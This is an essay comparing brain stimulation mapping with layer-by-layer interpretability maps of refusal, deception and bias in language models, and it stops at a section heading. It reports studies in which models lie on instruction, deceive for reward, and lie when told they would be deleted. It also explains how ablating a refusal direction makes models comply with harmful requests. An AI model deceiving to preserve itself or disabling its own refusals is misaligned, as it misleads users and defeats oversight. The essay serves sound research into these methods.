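# What brain stimulation mapping teaches about locating safety behavior across network depth

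## How a stimulation map and a depth map are made

Neurosurgeons use stimulation mapping to find the parts of a patient's brain that speech, movement and other functions depend on. The surgeon passes a small electric current into one spot on the exposed brain while the patient performs a task, watches whether the performance changes, and moves on to the next spot. The resulting map shows which places to spare during the operation.

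Interpretability, the study of how AI models work on the inside, uses a similar procedure. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and a researcher can interfere with one layer at a time and measure how much a behavior changes. A plot of that change against the layer is a depth map. For AI safety, the behaviors of most interest are the refusal of harmful requests, deception and social bias. Depth maps are useful because knowing where a model's refusals come from gives a better idea of where to monitor them, how to strengthen them, and how easily an attacker could remove them.

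Both procedures involve disturbing a place and inferring from the effects where a function is located. That inference can go wrong in several ways, and neurosurgeons have had roughly a century longer to discover them than researchers studying transformers. The comparison is only about method and doesn't assume that a transformer works like a brain.

### An awake mapping session

Surgeons map language most often when they remove gliomas, tumors that grow into brain tissue that may still be working. *Intraoperative functional brain mapping for glioma surgery* (Chen, Bergsneider and colleagues, 2026) describes the protocol used at the University of California San Francisco. In one study it cites, patients who had the whole tumor removed but were left with a neurological deficit lived no longer than patients who kept part of the tumor and had no deficit. Scans before the operation help with planning,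 but functional MRI has located language cortex correctly in as few as 43% of patients, so the surgeon tests the tissue directly.

Before the operation, the team takes a baseline by having the patient name pictures of objects, read single words and make up sentences. The team drops every item that gives the patient trouble, because an error on it during stimulation couldn't be attributed to the stimulation. A patient who gets more than 35% of the names wrong is not ready for mapping, and the San Francisco team first tries two or three days of drugs to reduce the swelling. *Surgery of highly eloquent gliomas primarily assessed as non-resectable* describes an equally strict filter at another hospital, where the team used only pictures that the patient had named fluently the day before surgery.

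In San Francisco the patient sleeps while the surgeon opens the skull over the tumor. The anesthetist stops the sedatives at least 15 minutes before testing, and the patient wakes. The surgeon chooses sites about 1 cm apart on the cortex where language seems likely, and holds a two-tipped probe to one of them for three or four seconds while the patient does a task, usually naming a picture. The surgeon starts with a low current and raises it within fixed limits. If the current sets off an afterdischarge, abnormal electrical activity that outlasts the stimulation, the surgeon turns it down, because an error during an afterdischarge might have nothing to do with the site. A neuropsychologist or language specialist judges each answer. In *Awake Craniotomy for Eloquent Region Glioblastoma Classified by Tumor Location*, patients had to begin every answer with "This picture is…". A patient who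 says those words and then stops can evidently still speak, so the problem is finding the name.

The surgeon tests each site at least three times, waiting four to ten seconds between stimulations and never stimulating the same site twice in a row. Alternating sites prevents a lingering effect of the last stimulation, or a short lapse of attention, from counting several times against the same site.

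A site is positive if the patient fails at least two of three trials. The patient fails a trial if speech stops (unless the current has disabled the muscles), if they cannot find the name or read the word, or if they say a wrong or garbled word. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at an error rate above 65%, and Ekert, Kirkman and colleagues (2021), in *A Data-Based Approach for Selecting Pre- and Intra-Operative Language Mapping Tasks*, set it at 66% or more. With three trials, both thresholds require at least two failures. *A pilot comparative study of intraoperative results and surgical outcomes*, from another team, reports the same rule.

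Some arithmetic shows why the rule needs the baseline. Suppose a patient fails a proportion p of trials with no current at all, and that trials are independent. The chance that a site with no role in language comes out positive is then

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

This is about 3% for p = 0.10 and 28% for p = 0.35, the San Francisco cutoff. A map made at p = 0.35 would be close to useless. Dropping the difficult items beforehand keeps p small.

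The surgeon marks each positive site with a numbered tag, leaves 5 to 10 mm of tissue around it, and cuts through the negative sites to reach the tumor. Below the surface, the surgeon alternates between cutting and stimulating. Because the San Francisco team opens the skull only as far as the borders of the tumor, they may find no positive sites. The surgeon then relies on negative results alone, though it is harder to establish how much those results prove. Other details vary widely. The hospital with the fluent-naming filter stimulated every 5 mm instead of every centimeter, and Ekert and colleagues note that language mapping has no standard protocol and that many hospitals test only one task.

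The technique grew out of animal experiments. In the early 1870s Fritsch and Hitzig in Germany, working on dogs, and David Ferrier in Britain, working on primates and other species, found that applying current to certain parts of the cortex moved the opposite side of the body, as *Transcranial brain stimulation* recounts. They had poor control over the dose. Experimenters of the period judged the current by how it felt on their own tongues, according to *Understanding Variable Motor Responses to Direct Electrical Stimulation* (Aaronson, Martinez Del Campo and colleagues, 2021). In 1874 the Cincinnati doctor Roberts Bartholow put needles into the brain of a woman whose skull a cancer had opened and produced muscle contractions on the opposite side of her body, as W. W. Norton's *Stimulation of the Conscious Human Brain* describes. She later fell into a coma and died after a seizure. *Ezio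 Sciammana early progenitor of cortical stimulation mapping* (Ritaccio, Casciato and colleagues) describes an Italian neurologist who repeated the demonstration in 1882. Harvey Cushing was stimulating awake patients by 1909. In the 1930s and 1940s Wilder Penfield made the method systematic, stimulating awake epilepsy patients to find the areas he should not remove. Unlike the animals, his patients could tell him what they experienced, as *A little history goes a long way* points out. George Ojemann later used the method to study language in detail. The long trains of pulses at 50 to 60 Hz that Penfield introduced are still the standard.

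### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through its layers in order. After the last layer, it converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It then outputs one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. LLaVA 1.6, an image and text model discussed below, has 40 layers and uses vectors of 5,120 numbers.

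Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, so that the vector for "it" can pick up something from the noun "it" refers to. The feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), then processes the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector and leave the old contents in place. If hₗ is the vector at some position when it enters layer l, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

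h′ₗ = hₗ + Attentionₗ(hₗ and the vectors at earlier positions)

hₗ₊₁ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ).

The running total h is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, and in a standard transformer it is the only channel from one layer to the next. This makes it a convenient place to intervene, because a change to h at layer 12 reaches everything the later layers compute.

### Four ways to intervene

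Steering adds a chosen direction to the residual stream while the model runs:

hₗ → hₗ + αv.

Here v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. The usual recipe for v takes two sets of prompts that differ in the behavior of interest, for instance harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless ones that it answers. The researcher records hₗ on every prompt, averages within each set, and subtracts:

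v = (mean of hₗ over harmful prompts) − (mean of hₗ over harmless prompts).

With a positive α the model should begin to refuse harmless requests. With a negative α it should begin to comply with harmful ones.

Ablation removes something and measures the loss. A researcher can set the output of a layer, an attention block or a weight matrix to zero, or to its average value. It is also possible to remove a single direction and leave the rest of the stream alone. If v̂ is v scaled to length one, the operation is

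hₗ → hₗ − (hₗ · v̂)v̂,

after which hₗ has no component along v̂ and is otherwise unchanged.

Activation patching needs two runs. The model processes prompt A and prompt B, which differ in one respect, and the researcher saves the activations from A. During a second pass over B, the saved activation from A replaces B's own at one layer and one position. If the output moves toward what A produced, the activation at that place carries some of the difference between the prompts. The readout is often a difference in log-probability between two possible answers, call it m, and a common score is

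(m with the patch − m on B) / (m on A − m on B),

which is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it carries over the whole difference.

Weight transplantation changes a model's parameters instead of its activations. Researchers copy the weights of a layer or a block of layers from one model into another with the same architecture, for example from a safety-trained model into the same model before that training, and test whether the second model then shows the behavior.

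These methods do not all test the same thing. Aaronson and colleagues distinguish positive responses, in which current makes a resting muscle contract, from negative responses, in which current stops something the patient is doing. Language mapping relies mainly on negative responses. Steering a model into refusing a request for a soup recipe is like a positive response, because it produces a behavior the input did not call for. It is evidence that the site can trigger refusal. Ablating a direction so that refusals disappear is like a negative response, and is evidence that refusal depends on the site under the conditions of the test. A site may well be able to trigger refusal without refusal depending on it, or the reverse.

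### From one layer to a depth map

Any of these interventions yields a depth map once the researcher repeats it layer by layer. Take an invented example, a model with 32 layers that refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests. The researcher subtracts the steering vector at layer 1, runs all 100 requests and counts the refusals, then restores the model and does the same at layer 2, and so on to layer 32. If R₀ is the refusal rate of the untouched model and Rₗ the rate with the intervention at layer l, the depth map is the plot of

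D(l) = Rₗ − R₀

against l. Suppose D stays near zero through layer 9, drops to −0.80 at layer 14 and is back near zero by layer 25. It is tempting to conclude that refusal sits at layer 14. The plot alone does not license that conclusion.

D depends on l, but also on the strength of the intervention, the prompts, the token positions at which the researcher intervenes, and the criterion for what counts as a refusal. In steering, it also depends on whether the researcher computes a new v at every layer or uses one v throughout. Two careful researchers could therefore draw different maps of the same model without either making a mistake.

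| | Stimulation map | Depth map |
|---|---|---|
| Site | A spot on the exposed cortex, often 1 cm from the next | A layer, or a component within a layer |
| Strength | Current, in milliamperes | α in steering; the share removed in ablation; the amount replaced in patching or transplantation |
| Readout | Naming errors, arrest of speech, movement | Refusal rate, difference in log-probability, score on a bias test |
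| Baseline | Items the patient handles reliably without current | The untouched model on the same prompts |
| Unit of variation | Trials within a patient, then patients | Prompts and random seeds within a model, then models |

Most of the differences between the two procedures favor the model. A researcher can erase all trace of the last trial by reloading the weights. A patient tires and may have a seizure during the operation; Chen and colleagues put the rate of focal seizures at 3.4 to 12.6%. A researcher can also run many identical copies at once and test every layer and position, whereas a surgeon can test only the exposed tissue, in a limited time with an awake patient. The researcher also controls the dose exactly. In the brain, Aaronson and colleagues explain, the resistance of the membrane over the cortex changes when exposed to air, so the same setting may deliver different currents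 at different times in one operation. Even a well-controlled current reaches, in a phrase they quote, "an unknown number and unknown kinds of cells at unknown locations".

The three-trial rule has no direct counterpart in depth mapping. If the model always outputs its most probable token, three trials on one prompt give the same answer. The variation has to come from different prompts, random seeds or models, and a depth map made with only one of each has, in effect, one trial per site.

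A deeper difference is that a transformer's layers process the signal in order, each feeding the next, while neighboring spots on the cortex lie side by side. Later layers may amplify or undo a disturbance at an early layer, but a disturbance at the last layer passes through no further layers. The height of a depth map at layer l therefore depends on both what that layer contributes and how much processing follows it. If the curve goes flat in the late layers, those layers may have no part in the behavior, or the outcome may already have been fixed by the time the signal reached them.

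### Language models with artificial aphasia

Some researchers damage a language model one layer at a time, give it the kind of test that clinicians use for aphasia (the loss of language after brain damage, most often from a stroke), and compare its errors with those of patients. This work uses the whole mapping procedure, from baseline to readout, but none of it concerns refusal or deception.

Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, damaged LLaVA 1.6 by multiplying weights in one layer by 1 + ε, where ε is random noise with standard deviation σ. They tried 4,000 combinations of layer, share of the layer's units and σ, each with 50 random seeds. They left the part of the model that processes images intact. They tested the damaged models on the Philadelphia Naming Test, 175 pictures that 278 stroke patients had also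 been tested on. Like the surgeons, they first removed items that failed at baseline, keeping the 158 pictures that the undamaged model named correctly.

For 97.8% of the patients, some setting reproduced the patient's counts in at least six of seven response categories, to within the amount patients' scores vary between sittings. But each patient got the best match from 4,000 settings and 50 seeds. When Yang and colleagues drew only five settings at random, the rate was 34.9%. Artificial profiles, which kept the frequency of each category but broke the links between categories, matched 25.8% of the time. So the model's errors do combine somewhat as patients' errors do, but the effect is much smaller than one might conclude from the 97.8% figure.

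Nor does a match in proportions mean that the same pictures cause the trouble. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, therefore compared the same model with 88 patients picture by picture. In six of eight response categories the rates for individual pictures were correlated, at 0.32 to 0.50. The two exceptions both involve sound: real words that sound like the target, such as "mat" for "cat", and invented words that do not resemble it. The team had predicted both failures from the model's design, since a model that outputs tokens has no stage at which it assembles speech sounds. To my mind—

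and the correlations are modest—this is the strongest result in the series, because the prediction could have failed.

Damaged text-only models look less like patients. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, took five models of about a billion parameters each and set fractions of the weights to zero in one matrix of one layer at a time. They scored 112,426 outputs for symptoms of aphasia and compared them with 6,000 samples of human language, mostly from people with aphasia. Repetition loops appeared in 43.4% of the models' outputs and 10.9% of the human samples, while failure to find a word appeared in 0.3% and 22.2%. In a smaller set checked by experts, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classical aphasia syndrome, but none of the 255 model texts did. Part of the gap may come from the decoding method, since always taking the most probable token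 encourages loops.

The findings on depth conflict. Roll and colleagues found that early layers mattered most and that damage beyond about 70% of the way through had almost no effect. Yang and Guan's team found a similar pattern in LLaVA, where average naming accuracy was 20.2% with noise in the first layer and 71.9% with noise in the last. But in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), using the same model and type of noise, describe the first five layers as comparatively robust. Their noise started at a standard deviation of 0.1, while Yang and Guan's started at 1.1, which may be enough to explain the disagreement.

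Fridriksson and colleagues mainly wanted to check the model's errors against real brain damage. They trained a regression on patient data to predict the location of brain damage from naming errors, then applied it to the damaged model's errors. In 67% of 1,987 naming conditions, the predicted damage was more similar to that of the five patients with the most similar errors than to that of five random patients. The average gain in correlation was only 0.013.

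Model size also matters. When Roll and colleagues tested a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, removing a component from a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, and symptoms reappeared only when they damaged several layers at once. Sweeping that model one layer at a time with the same readout would have produced a map with no positive sites.

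## What depth maps of refusal, deception and bias report

Researchers have drawn depth maps of safety behavior in a small number of open models, most with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The maps look more alike than they are because nearly all of them give their results as a range of layers, although the methods differ. Some researchers remove features from the residual stream, others copy weights from one model to another, and others only check at which layers a classifier can tell a lie from an honest answer.

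### Refusal in the activations

The best-known result on refusal comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). The team extracted one difference-in-means direction from each chat model they studied. The models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but far fewer once the team ablated the direction. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless instructions. The team concluded that the direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal. But they ablated it at every layer and token position at once, so the result is not a depth map and doesn't show which layers matter.

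A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals because a request is unsafe, beyond the model's abilities, or too vague. It found that each category had its own direction, with the safety categories closest to one another, but steering along any of them had much the same effect on how often the model refused. A depth map of "refusal" made from one set of prompts may therefore show only one kind of refusal.

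Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tested whether refusals of harmful requests depend on the same layers as refusals to reveal the model's hidden instructions. They studied Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google model with 42 layers, using a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that represents an activation as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. For each kind of refusal, they chose the features most associated with it and switched them off at one layer.

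The unmodified model refused every harmful request and every question about itself in the test. With the harm features at layer 20 switched off, it refused 55% of the harmful requests and still refused all the questions about itself. With the self-reference features at that layer switched off, it refused 35% of the questions about itself and 95% of the harmful requests. Switching off random features changed nothing. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and take it as good evidence that two functions rely on partly separate machinery.

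The comparison across depth is weaker. A language model graded each answer for compliance from 0 to 5, and Khindkar and Povarova measured how much the grade rose at three layers:

| Layer | Harm features off, harmful requests | Self-reference features off, questions about the model |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | +0.05 | +0.35 |
| 20 | +0.85 | +0.20 |
| 31 | +0.75 | +0.20 |

They conclude that the two mechanisms have different layer profiles, with self-reference detectable from layer 9 and harm emerging at layer 20. The harm column supports this conclusion, but they sampled only 3 of 42 layers, so the effect could begin anywhere between layers 9 and 20. There is very little support in the self-reference column, where the 95% confidence interval at layer 20 runs from −0.15 to +0.55. Each figure is based on 10 to 20 prompts, and the true curve could be flat at zero.

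The same intervention at layer 20 cut the self-reference refusal rate by 65 percentage points but barely changed the compliance grade. Most of the lost refusals had become deflections, in which the model changed the subject and still disclosed nothing. Researchers would therefore have marked layer 20 as a strong positive site if they counted refusal phrases, but as a doubtful one if they graded disclosure.

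The harm features change with depth. At layer 9 they respond to things like step-by-step guides and chemical reactions, and at layer 31 to apologies and safety warnings. Switching them off at layer 31 also affected responses to questions about the model (+0.65), which fits the idea that late layers handle the wording of any refusal. The three points in the harm column therefore do not all measure the same thing.

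Khindkar and Povarova's main experiment supports this. They added the harm direction at layer 20 while the model was answering questions about itself. The model still refused, but the stated reason was now danger. Safety vocabulary rose from 2.55 to 10.37 words and phrases per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.16 when they added a random direction of the same size. The same effect appeared, more weakly, at layer 12 of the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B-IT. Counting refusals alone would have shown almost no effect at either layer.

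### Refusal in the weights

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, looked for the weights that transfer refusal from a safety-trained model to one without that training. They copied part of the safety-trained model into a partner with the same architecture and counted how many harmful requests the hybrid refused. They tested two pairs: two Qwen models with 28 layers each (RealSafe-R1-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B) and two Llama models with 32 layers each (saferlhf_ultra_sft and Llama-3.1-8B).

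The team took up to 30 requests from each of three benchmarks (TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench), keeping only those that the safety-trained model refused and its partner answered. A hybrid with nothing copied should therefore score about 0 out of 30, and one with everything copied about 30. The team inspected every answer by hand.

| Weights copied | Qwen pair: TwinPrompt | Qwen pair: SGXSTest | Qwen pair: AdvBench | Llama pair: TwinPrompt | Llama pair: SGXSTest | Llama pair: AdvBench |
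|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First five layers | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle five layers | 8 | 2 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Last five layers | 4 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First half | 8 | 11 | 10 | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Second half | 9 | 11 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| All attention weights | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All MLP weights | 19 | 17 | 27 | 21 | 4 | 17 |

The clearest result is that the MLPs transfer at least 2.7 times as many refusals as attention does. Part of this difference may arise because the MLPs in both architectures have several times as many weights as the attention blocks, and the comparison doesn't adjust for that.

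In the Llama pair, the three five-layer transplants produced one refusal in 270 trials. Transplanting the first half of the network produced 18 refusals in 30 trials on TwinPrompt alone. A researcher who tested only five layers at a time would have found no site for refusal. Similarly, damaging single layers produced no symptoms in Roll and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model.

For a finer map, Zong and colleagues divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers, numbered from 0, and copied one block at a time. In the Qwen pair, the refusals out of 30 were:

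| MLP layers copied | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4–7 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 8–11 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| 12–15 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| 16–19 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 20–23 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 24–27 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

In the Llama pair, layers 8 to 11 produced two refusals on TwinPrompt and one on AdvBench, and layers 4 to 7 produced one on TwinPrompt. There were no other refusals.

The team then ran a greedy search for each pair and benchmark. The search starts from the untrained model and repeatedly adds the block that raises refusals most, until it has added them all. All six searches added layers 8 to 11 first, which is the paper's main evidence that refusal is concentrated at that depth.

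All six searches picked the same block first, but the counts barely separated it from the others. In four of the searches it beat its nearest rival by a single prompt (7 to 6, 10 to 9, 2 to 1 and 1 to 0). On SGXSTest it tied with four other blocks in the Qwen pair, and no block produced any refusals in the Llama pair. Both ties were broken by the number of answers that were safe without being refusals. If every search had picked its first block at random, all six would have agreed about once in 25,000 times. But the three searches within a pair test the same hybrid models, so they are far from independent. If each pair counts as one draw, the chance of agreement is one in eight. The searches agree on little after the first block.

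A larger test on the Qwen pair, with 100 new harmful prompts filtered in the same way, points in the same direction but does not settle the matter. Layers 8 to 11 again produced the most refusals of any four-layer block, with 13, but layers 20 to 23 produced 11. The first five, middle five and last five layers produced eight each, so that map is flat. The second half of the network produced 44 refusals and the first half 24, even though layers 8 to 11 are in the first half. Most likely, layers 8 to 11 carry somewhat more of the transferable refusal than any other block of the same size, but most of it lies elsewhere.

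The refusals produced by individual blocks also do not sum to the number produced by the full set. In the Llama pair on TwinPrompt, copying the eight blocks separately produced three refusals in total, while copying them together produced 21. In the Qwen pair, the separate counts sum to 25, but the full set produced 19. Adding blocks sometimes lowered the count. The Qwen hybrid reached 24 refusals on TwinPrompt with six blocks and fell to 19 with the seventh, and the Llama hybrid dropped from 8 to 4 on SGXSTest. The count fell at some point in five of the six searches, though several of these declines were of one prompt, and the models generated their answers with some randomness.

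The same thing happens inside the block. In the Qwen pair on SGXSTest, layer 8 alone produced five refusals, layers 8 and 10 together produced none, and the whole block produced three. If a layer's effect depends this much on which other layers are in place, a single number per layer can't describe it.

In the larger test, copying all the MLPs also made the Qwen hybrid refuse 33 of 100 harmless prompts, while copying only layers 8 to 11 made it refuse one. The few refusals that this block transfers are therefore fairly specific to harmful prompts, which is perhaps a better argument for its importance than its narrow lead in the searches.

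### Deception

Most maps of deception start with a model instructed to lie. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give false answers to simple factual questions, such as what the capital of Australia is. They set the output of chosen components to zero and scored the answers on a scale from truth to convincing lie, averaging over 200 examples.

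They concentrated on the few fixed formatting tokens between the end of the question and the start of the chat model's answer. Zeroing the MLPs at those tokens, five layers at a time, disrupted lying when the window fell roughly within layers 1 to 15. Blocking attention showed the order of the steps in more detail. The subject of the question reached the formatting tokens at around layer 10, the instruction to lie reached them at around layers 11 and 12, and the result reached the last token before the answer at around layer 13.

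Gibberish also lowers the lying score, so a drop might only have meant that the model was broken. Huan and colleagues therefore checked the answers separately and found that the model had gone back to telling the truth. When they told it to be truthful from the start, zeroing the same MLPs made little difference. They conclude that the formatting tokens are used specifically for lying. The control does not fully support this conclusion, because lying also required the model to follow an extra instruction, and they did not test one unrelated to honesty, such as answering in French.

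A greedy search found 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the parallel units within attention layers, whose removal reduced lying from over 90% to the rate of ordinary factual error. Huan and colleagues also steered the model toward honesty at layers 10 to 15, which raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60% even though the model had been told to lie.

They repeated the tracing on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, and found a similar structure in later layers. It spans layers 13 to 23 according to the text, but 10 to 20 according to a figure caption. Either way, a layer range from Llama does not apply to Qwen, even as a fraction of total depth.

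Safety researchers worry about models that mislead someone because doing so serves a goal, and lying on command is a poor proxy for that. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, built five situations that reward deception without asking for it. In one, the model sells a used car whose defects only it knows about, and in another it bluffs at cards. The state of the game or sale determines whether an answer is deceptive, so nobody has to judge intent. This method can mislabel honest mistakes, as in a maze task where any advice that isn't on a shortest path counts as deceptive.

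Their first map runs along the text instead of through the layers. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer. Merrill and Srivastava cut that reasoning off after a given sentence, generated 50 continuations from there, and counted how many ended in deception. If *p*(*k*) is the deception rate after sentence *k*, the sentence is a commitment point when

p(k) − p(k − 1) > 0.3.

Across four models and 100,000 reasoning traces, the first such point in a deceptive trace came on average 57% to 67% of the way through. Only 16% to 58% of deceptive traces, depending on the model, had a detected jump of that size, and in three of the four models most had none.

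The second map covers the attention heads involved. At each commitment point, the team compared a deceptive sentence with an honest alternative that followed the same text. They estimated how much each head contributed to the difference, then patched activations from the honest version into the heads that contributed most. Patching 8 to 128 heads, 0.8% to 8.3% of the total, lowered the probability of the deceptive sentence by 45.5% to 75.4% in the card game used to select them. In the other four situations, it lowered the probability by 30.7% to 77.3%, much more than patching random heads did. This transfer across situations is the best evidence in any of these deception studies that a localized component has a general effect.

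However, the readout is narrow, because a model that is less likely to write one particular deceptive sentence may write another. When the team used one model's heads to steer it as it generated text, its rate of actual deception fell from 63.0% to 51.9%. They steered only the first 50 tokens, so steering for longer might reduce deception further.

Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025), in *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, mapped deception in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 64 layers. They told the model that it would be deleted if it revealed the truth, and it then lied at least 60% of the time in every category of simple facts. At each layer, they used 400 statements to compute the main direction that separated activations under the threat from activations under a neutral prompt, then tested whether that direction could identify deception. Accuracy was low in the early layers and high in the middle layers,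 reaching 89%, but it dropped at layers 38 and 51.

Because the scores were steadier after layer 38, the team steered at layers 39 to 55 simultaneously. Under a prompt that left the model free to lie or be honest, steering raised the rate of lying from 0 to 40%, and another 8% of answers broke the required format. Steering in that range can therefore produce lies, but other layers might work as well, since the team reports no comparison with steering at, say, layers 15 to 31. The steering direction may also represent the threat as much as the deception, because the prompts it came from differed in both.

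### Bias

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) began by testing Llama 3 70B for racial stereotypes with and without alignment training. Training cut biased answers from 49.6% to 8.13% when the model was asked outright whether it agreed with a stereotype. But it raised stereotyped pairings from 64.1% to 91.4% when the model was asked to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". Random pairing would give 50%.

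The team suspected that the aligned model was treating the two words as colors, so that nothing prompted it to be careful. They tested this on the 8-billion-parameter version, which has 32 layers, by patching its activations for "black" and "white" into a separate prompt that asked whether a hidden word referred to race or color. Their score was

r = ΔP(color) − ΔP(race),

where Δ*P* is the change in an answer's probability caused by the patch, averaged over all layers. The aligned model scored 0.188, almost exactly what it scored when the prompt stated that the words were colors (0.189). With names that suggest race, such as DeShawn and Jake, the score was −0.345. The base model scored −0.022, so its activations leaned neither way.

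Sun and colleagues describe this as a failure in the early layers. The score averages over depth, so it can't show where the failure occurs. The evidence about layers comes from a second experiment, in which they replaced the activations of the two words with activations from a prompt that was plainly about race, ten consecutive layers at a time. Replacing them at layers 5 to 14 reduced the pairing of "black" with negative words from 100% to 75%, with guilt from 100% to 82.5%, and with weapons from 90% to 70%. After layer 18, the replacement had little or no effect. By then, the model may already have copied the relevant information from the two words to later positions in the text.

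Fine-tuning located the bias less clearly. The team trained only some of the model's layers on 431 examples that treat "black" and "white" as racial terms. Training layers 1 to 20 cut the average bias from 97.3% to 42.3%, and training layers 21 to 32 cut it to 58.7%. So changing the weights of the late layers removed a good deal of bias, although replacing activations there had removed almost none. Training the early layers may have reduced bias more partly because there were 20 of them and only 12 late layers. It also did less damage to the model, which failed to give a proper answer on a test of explicit bias 3.7% of the time, compared with 17.4% after training the late layers.

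The best layer may also depend on the type of question. The Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ) includes ambiguous questions, where the text doesn't contain the answer and the model should say so, and disambiguated questions, where the text does contain it. In *Control Reinforcement Learning*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) trained a small network to choose one sparse-autoencoder feature to amplify at each token, and used validation data to find the layer where this worked best. In Llama-3.1-8B, that layer was early in the network for ambiguous questions (layer 7) and late for disambiguated ones (layer 30).

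Accuracy rose only slightly, though, from 83.97% to 85.04% at layer 7 and from 90.07% to 90.16% at layer 30. A gain of 0.09 percentage points gives little reason to prefer layer 30 to any other layer. In Gemma-2-2B, the main results give layer 5 for both types of question, but Cho and colleagues report in an appendix that separate sweeps at fixed strengths gave the two types different best layers.

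### Four meanings of "located at layer k"

In this literature, "located at layer *k*" can mean four things. A behavior is decodable at layer *k* if a classifier can predict it from that layer's activations alone. It is changeable there if some intervention at the layer alters it. It is needed there if removing the layer's contribution eliminates it. Training altered it there if copying the layer's trained weights into an untrained model transfers the behavior.

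| Map | Behavior | Layers in the model | Layers named | Sense of "located" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khindkar and Povarova | Refusal of harmful requests | 42 | 20 and 31, but not 9 | Needed |
| Zong and colleagues | Refusal | 28 and 32 | 8–11 | Altered by training |
| Huan and colleagues | Lying on instruction | 32 | MLPs 1–15, attention 10–13 | Needed |
| Huan and colleagues | Lying on instruction | 32 | 10–15 | Changeable |
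| Huan and colleagues | Lying on instruction | 32 | 15–30 | Decodable |
| Wang and colleagues | Lying under threat | 64 | 39–55 | Decodable, then changeable |
| Sun and colleagues | Racial association | 32 | 5–14 | Changeable |
| Cho and colleagues | Answers to BBQ | 32 | 7 or 30 | Changeable |

The three rows for Huan and colleagues concern one behavior in one model. The signal that distinguishes lying from honesty is strongest at layers 15 to 30, after the layers on which lying most depends. Huan and colleagues suggest that the later layers refine a lie that earlier ones have already formed. The residual stream would produce some of this pattern anyway, because information written to it at layer 12 often remains readable at layer 25. A decoding map is therefore better at showing where information first appears than where the model uses it.

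Brain imaging has the same limitation. Functional MRI detects activity that accompanies speech, and surgeons still stimulate the tissue before deciding what to cut. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, used decoding scores to choose which layers to steer.

Steering a layer can also change refusal when the model doesn't need that layer to refuse. If each of two layers can produce a refusal on its own, steering either one will change the behavior, even though removing just one leaves it intact. Now suppose a model already recognizes harmful requests before safety training, and the training only connects that recognition to refusal. The model would need the recognition layers to refuse, but copying them would transfer nothing because training never changed them. Zong and colleagues copied weights only from the safety-trained model into its partner. They did not do the reverse, which would test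 whether the safety-trained model needs layers 8 to 11 to refuse.

The right sense of "location" depends on what the map is for. A monitor needs a layer where the behavior can be decoded, while strengthening refusals requires a layer where it can be changed. How easily an attacker could disable a behavior depends on which layers are necessary for it and whether other parts of the network can take over. It would be a mistake to place a refusal monitor at layers 8 to 11 based on the transplant results, because those experiments did not test whether refusal can be decoded from the activations there.

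## Setting the strength of the intervention

An intervention at a site may have no effect on a behavior because the site plays no part in it, or because the intervention was too weak. It may also have an effect only because it was strong enough to disturb almost anything. A difference in strength may explain the conflicting results on LLaVA's first five layers. Surgeons have no formula for the right current and have to find it during each operation.

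### Finding the current

According to *Intraoperative Neuromonitoring During Resection of Gliomas Involving Eloquent Areas*, the surgeon in awake glioma surgery usually starts at 1 mA and raises the current by 0.5 to 1 mA at a time until stimulation produces a functional response or an afterdischarge. Chen and colleagues start language mapping at 2 mA, go no higher than 4 mA, and lower the current by 1 mA after an afterdischarge. A specialist can also monitor the cortex's electrical activity, because seizure activity too slight to notice otherwise can cause errors at sites that language doesn't depend on.

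Other hospitals use much higher currents. *Electrical Cortical Stimulation for Language Mapping in Epilepsy Surgery*, a systematic review, found protocols that began at 1 mA and went up to 17.5 mA, with most language errors appearing at the highest currents. *Direct Exploration of the Role of the Ventral Anterior Temporal Lobe* describes tests at 10 to 15 mA, lowered to 8 or 9 mA when afterdischarges were frequent.

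The hospitals' doses differ somewhat less than these currents do, because the dose also depends on the pulse duration and the size and spacing of the electrodes. The charge in a pulse is its current times its duration, so 12 mA for 0.3 ms delivers 3.6 microcoulombs, while 4 mA for 1 ms delivers 4.

### One ceiling or many

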